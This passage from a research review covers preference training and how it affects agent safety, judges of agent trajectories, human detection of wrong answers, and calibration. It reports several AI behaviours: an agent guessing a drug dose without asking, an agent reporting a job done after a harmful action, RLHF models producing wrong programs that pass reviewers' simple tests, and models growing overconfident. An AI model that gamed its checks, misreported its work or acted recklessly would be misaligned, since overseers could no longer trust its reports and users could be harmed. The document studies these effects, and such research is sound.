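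*Thomson* (2026) reports a slight drop in a group of skills that includes tool use, instruction-following and multi-turn consistency after a first DPO stage, with the largest gains in multilingual ability, reasoning and safety. Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on medium-sized models with legal data. On average, the models forgot roughly as much as with DPO, but some lost more in the group of skills that includes tool use.

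No study isolates the effect of fine-tuning on general preferences on long interactions. The evidence consists of one clear gain, a few gains within noise and some small losses, all from different training recipes.

### Safety and helpfulness in ToolEmu

The most detailed experiment on preference training for agents is in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). It used preferences about agent tasks, so it shows how such training can change what an agent does, but it doesn't test whether the effects of preference training on general queries transfer to agent tasks.

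Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. The agent receives an instruction and a list of tools, then chooses an action. A second language model generates a plausible result, and the cycle repeats until the agent marks the task as finished. A third model then scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3, using a list of risks that the agent is never given.

Most of the requests are legitimate but leave something out. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of metformin, a diabetes drug, without naming the dose. Qwen 2.5 7B first tried to change the record without reading it. It then looked up the current prescription of 1,000 mg twice a day and guessed at an increase to 1,500 mg. This trajectory scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness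 and 3 for safety.

Plaut built the preference data by running 27 models on every task and pairing trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He then applied DPO to four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using half the tasks for training and half for testing. He trained some models on safety alone, some on helpfulness alone, some on one after the other, and some on the average of the two. He repeated each configuration with three random seeds and two judge models, and always tested with the judge that had not supplied the training scores.

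None of the four models was safe at the start. They scored between 1.4 and 1.8 for safety according to one judge, although their developers had already given them safety training. Safety training for chat had evidently not made them careful with tools. This is the closest the study comes to testing transfer, but the test is weak because there are no scores from before that training. Plaut found a "bias for action" in all 19 open-weight models he examined, meaning that they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

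Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo his own safety training. To measure this, he compared the safety of a model trained on safety and then helpfulness with that of models trained on only one of them:

$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(\text{both in turn})-\text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{Safety}(\text{safety only})-\text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

When safety training came first, an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted through helpfulness training, at both strengths of KL regularisation tested. In the opposite order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted through safety training at one strength and 4% at the other.

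Across all configurations, models that became safer became less helpful, and the changes in the two scores fell close to a single downward line ($R^2=0.77$). Even training on both scores together only moved models along this line. Yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the preference data, which included trajectories that were both safe and helpful.

The rule for choosing pairs may explain much of this. Plaut lists typical scores for different kinds of behaviour:

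| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Points out what is missing and offers options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gathers information, then acts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rejected trajectory had to score at least 2 points below the chosen one, so it could score no more than 1. Pointing out what is missing scores 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training would almost never penalise it, but safety training would often penalise reckless action. This difference could explain much of the gap in persistence.

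The same rule weakened the combined training. A rejected trajectory needed an average score of 1 or less, which excluded typical refusals (1.5) and typical reckless successes (1.5 to 2). Most pairs must therefore have contrasted excellent trajectories with ones that were both unsafe and unhelpful, from which an agent learns little about avoiding either refusal or recklessness. Plaut acknowledges that there were also far fewer of these pairs. Although the trade-off is good evidence about these training runs, it is weak evidence that agents must give up helpfulness to become safe.

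Plaut also notes that he used one method, one benchmark and models much weaker than the best available. He could not rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make safety look more durable than it is.

### Why good habits in chat may not carry over

A reward model that scores only the final message, as Nemotron-Cascade's normally did, can't evaluate the actions behind it. Scoring only the final message is reasonable when the task is to write a letter, because the letter is the whole product. But if an agent deletes the wrong file and then politely reports that the job is done, the report may score well, and GRPO would then make every step that led to it more likely, including the deletion.

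Preference training can make a model agree with a user's mistakes, and judges sometimes favour persuasive answers that are wrong. In a chat, the user can check an answer before acting on it, but an agent that accepts a false premise may act on it, for example by sending an email, before the user can check.

Finishing promptly seemed to be the most helpful habit in mathematics and programming, but it could also be harmful in agent tasks. An agent often needs to look something up, test its work or ask a question before it finishes. In the metformin task, the fastest way to complete the request was to guess the dose. Training on short general queries does little to teach a model the difference between rambling and useful checking.

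Long tasks magnify small changes in reliability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 93% | 23% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |

Small gains in reliability compound over a multi-step task, as do the errors that researchers often cite as a reason to doubt that skills will carry over to agents. If preference training makes each step slightly more reliable, the benefit grows with the length of the task. The damage also grows with length if training makes the model slightly too eager to act. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which weakens the effect.

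Skills don't transfer easily even between agent tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one simulated environment at a time (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household or a science laboratory) and tested it in the others. Its success rate rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the training environment but fell in 16 of 18 comparisons elsewhere. For example, after training on household tasks, one version of the model dropped from 38.3% to 30.5% in the shop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in the laboratory.

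Those models were trained on rewards for success rather than preferences, and in a single narrow environment. General queries are far more varied, so training on them may cause less forgetting. But if training on household tasks doesn't improve laboratory work, training on letter writing may not either. Liu, Guan and colleagues found that step-by-step thinking during training helped preserve performance in other environments.

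### Preferences over whole trajectories

A more direct approach is to compare complete trajectories, including every tool call and its result. This requires a judge that can distinguish good trajectories from bad ones, which current judges often fail to do.

Wang, Hu and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to test this in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026). It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories covering planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests and cases where the available tools don't help. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models. The researchers made the rest by inserting faults, such as an invented tool result or a forgotten constraint. Panels of language models labelled the pairs, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed well with each other.

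The table shows how often four judges picked the better trajectory. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361 pairs) | Safety refusal (51 pairs) | Average over seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, a general model | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, a general model | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
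| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B), a reward model | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 66.5% |

No judge averaged more than 70%. Some categories are small, with standard errors of 6 or 7 points, so GPT-5's score on hard planning is consistent with guessing. GPT-5's lead over these reward models on safety, however, is too large to be noise. The reward models did relatively well at error recovery, perhaps because error messages give them an obvious signal.

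Reward models seem much better at judging ordinary answers. The one used for Nemotron-Cascade scored 95% on RewardBench overall. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject, but a high score on single answers doesn't guarantee good judgement of an agent's work.

Accuracy also depended on input length. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. General models declined most steeply, probably because they had to read both trajectories at once, whereas the reward models scored each one separately. This is a serious limitation because agents most need good feedback on long tasks.

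The mistakes followed patterns that training could reinforce:

- Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly.
- When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges rewarded agents for completing the original plan.
- They gave credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the same failed call.
- After a long series of helpful steps, they often overlooked a safety violation at the end.

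An agent trained on such judgements could learn to take unnecessary actions. Showing the judge every action doesn't prevent this if the judge treats activity as a sign of quality. However, Plan-RewardBench tests only the judges, so it doesn't measure how much these errors would harm training.

Narrower comparisons may be easier to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe two projects from 2025, both called ToolRM. One trains reward models to tell correct function calls from incorrect ones. The other scores individual responses from longer trajectories, together with the context that led to them. Neither can check whether the whole plan made sense, but each gives feedback on a specific decision.

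*Thomson* uses preference training to prepare research agents for later reinforcement learning. Its developers split completed trajectories at decisions that shaped the rest of the work. Each preference pair keeps the history up to one of these decisions and offers a better and a worse continuation, such as searching for evidence or answering without it. Because both continuations share the same history, DPO trains only on the decision itself.

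Preference training on function calls can work with very little data. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026), DPO on 393 function-calling pairs improved Qwen3-4B's function calls and its overall score on τ²-bench, a test of multi-turn conversations with tools. The training also improved the model's ordinary programming, as measured by MBPP+, a set of short Python problems.

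## Studies with human judges

People who rely on a model need to notice its wrong answers, and benchmarks that count correct answers don't measure whether they can. Preference training could make wrong answers harder to notice without lowering any benchmark score, because judges can only reward answers that look right to them.

### Do people accept more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers that two models gave before and after RLHF. One model answered reading comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. Both models had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on their task.

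For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

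Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Answers approved | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
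|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each experiment. With that sample size, the 18-point rise for programming has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it is probably real, although only ten people judged the programs. Nine of the ten made more mistakes when judging programs written by the model after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on each of these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra mistakes weren't due to less effort.

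When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only programs that passed every test, more programs were correct, and the rate at which judges accepted wrong ones rose much less. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

### How the wrong programs changed

Before RLHF, a wrong program usually failed the first test a judge wrote, but after RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one example, the judge rejected a pre-RLHF program that passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests and accepted a post-RLHF program that passed only 26.8%.

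The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges relied more on their own tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious faults that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Every correct program passes the two simplest tests, so reward was positively correlated with correctness and accuracy should have risen. It barely did, so the model probably learned tricks for passing simple tests instead of choosing its correct solutions more often.

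Errors could become harder to spot even with a better reward. An output that loops or stops halfway has obviously failed. In the earlier worked example, a reward for finishing improved accuracy but raised the share of failures that looked like complete answers from 50% to 73%. More orderly trajectories can therefore leave a reviewer with fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors need careful checking.

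### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading experiments. During RLHF, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. The reward models received no passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn correct answers, and the reward models could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

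They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and prompted for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers argue that many developers also shorten inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges can't check long documents in limited time. The second argument has some merit, but their own judges did have the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper never mentions the shortening. The reading results are weak evidence about RLHF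 when the model and the judge have the information they need.

The programming result holds up better, although the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws in the setup explained most of the effect. If they are right about the limit, pressure to finish within a fixed length can make programs harder to check, even though similar pressure probably helped Nemotron-Cascade's reasoning.

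Neither experiment measures transfer from general queries, because the models were trained on the same kinds of task that the judges later assessed. The programming reward was a crude imitation of how hurried people check code, not a preference in the strict sense. The study is best read as evidence of the effects a poor preference signal can have.

### Reviewing AI-written code

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that fewer errors get past a reviewer. In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF cut the 8B thinking model's failures on LiveCodeBench v6 from 43.3% to 32.7%. If reviewers accepted its wrong programs at the rates that Wen and colleagues measured, 29.6% before RLHF and 47.9% after, the number of wrong programs that passed review would rise from 12.8 to 15.7 per 100 problems. That number would fall only if reviewers accepted less than 39% of the wrong programs after RLHF. Nemotron-Cascade's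 reward was very different from the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used, so the true acceptance rates for its wrong programs could be much lower.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human programs with those of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. This suggests that readable code can still contain serious faults. Because the study compared models with people, it doesn't show what preference training changed.

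Developers may also catch problems after accepting a suggestion. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers readily accept AI suggestions but keep only 52% of them. They may discard code for many reasons, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they notice.

A classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), comes closer to measuring that. It planted small, realistic bugs in AI-written code and tracked how students responded to these and to the AI's own bugs over 2,636 sessions. Researchers could adapt this design by giving reviewers programs with naturally occurring bugs that a model wrote just before and just after preference training.

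AI reviewers might help. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models accepted only 1.0% of wrong programs but rejected 10.6% of correct ones. Asking them to explain their verdicts and propose fixes raised false rejections to 16.0% and hardly changed false acceptances. These figures aren't directly comparable with the students' because the programs were different, and they don't show how well AI reviewers would do on programs from a model trained to satisfy an AI judge.

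### Confidence before and after training

People can't check every answer, so they need to know which ones to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gaps:

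$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early and influential comparison of the model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made them much less accurate. Average scores across 28 sets of multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% after RLHF. On the six mathematics exams, the average rose from 53.9% to 55.0%, with scores on individual exams changing by up to 12 points, or three questions on a 25-question exam.

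OpenAI gave both versions worked examples in the prompt. These may have brought out ability in the base model that RLHF would otherwise have appeared to add. Anthropic's prompt had a similar effect on its code model on HumanEval.

Preference training can raise a model's accuracy while damaging its calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, so the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers, its accuracy is 58% ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Now suppose preference training with $\beta=0.5$ gives the likelier answer a reward advantage of 1. That answer's probability rises to about 95%, and the model's accuracy rises to 68%. Training has added no information about which answer is right, and the model now assigns a probability of 95% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

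DPO has no term that would prevent this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the DPO loss is based on which of two answers people prefer, so nothing ties an answer's probability to its chance of being correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives two more explanations from earlier work: reward models may favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and training may shift probability from other plausible answers to a single preferred one.

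In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to the 8B version of Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. They called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below comes from their figures for right and wrong confident answers.

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
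|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

From the base model to the DPO model, confident errors became almost ten times as common and confident correct answers more than three times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, and SFT caused about half of that increase. The final 13% is less alarming than it looks, because a three-token answer with 95% probability on each token has only an 86% probability overall. Preference training evidently contributed to this model's overconfidence, but so did the stages before and after it.

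Other studies disagree about how general the problem is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that even small base models are well calibrated and that post-training can undo this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower expected calibration error than their base versions at every size tested. Huang, Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found the opposite. The result may depend on the questions and on how researchers measure confidence.

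For mathematics, the most direct evidence comes from Nikazad and Ramanujan's *Forward versus Backward* (2026). They applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, then asked the model to check its own answers to 350 GSM8K problems.

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 |
| Wrong answers the model flagged | 40 (67.8%) | 21 (44.7%) |
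| Wrong answers it missed | 19 | 26 |

The model made fewer mistakes but flagged a smaller share of them. The accuracy gain is within the noise for 350 problems, but the drop in flagged errors is probably real. The model also rejected fewer of its correct answers, so it seems to have become more willing to approve answers, whether right or wrong. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained another copy on pairs of good and bad verdicts, and it too flagged fewer of its errors (46.3%). Those pairs were about mathematics, so this drop didn't transfer from general queries either.

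Benchmarks give developers little reason to fix overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' 2025 point that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing. If developers choose checkpoints by such scores, they will tend to favour models that guess.

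Preference training can also improve calibration if the preference pairs favor it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds pairs by correcting the confidence stated for each claim without changing the claims. DPO on these pairs made the model less confident in wrong claims and more confident in correct ones. Developers can also repair calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning improved the calibration of DPO models based on Tülu and Olmo 2. So did temperature scaling, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers without changing their order.
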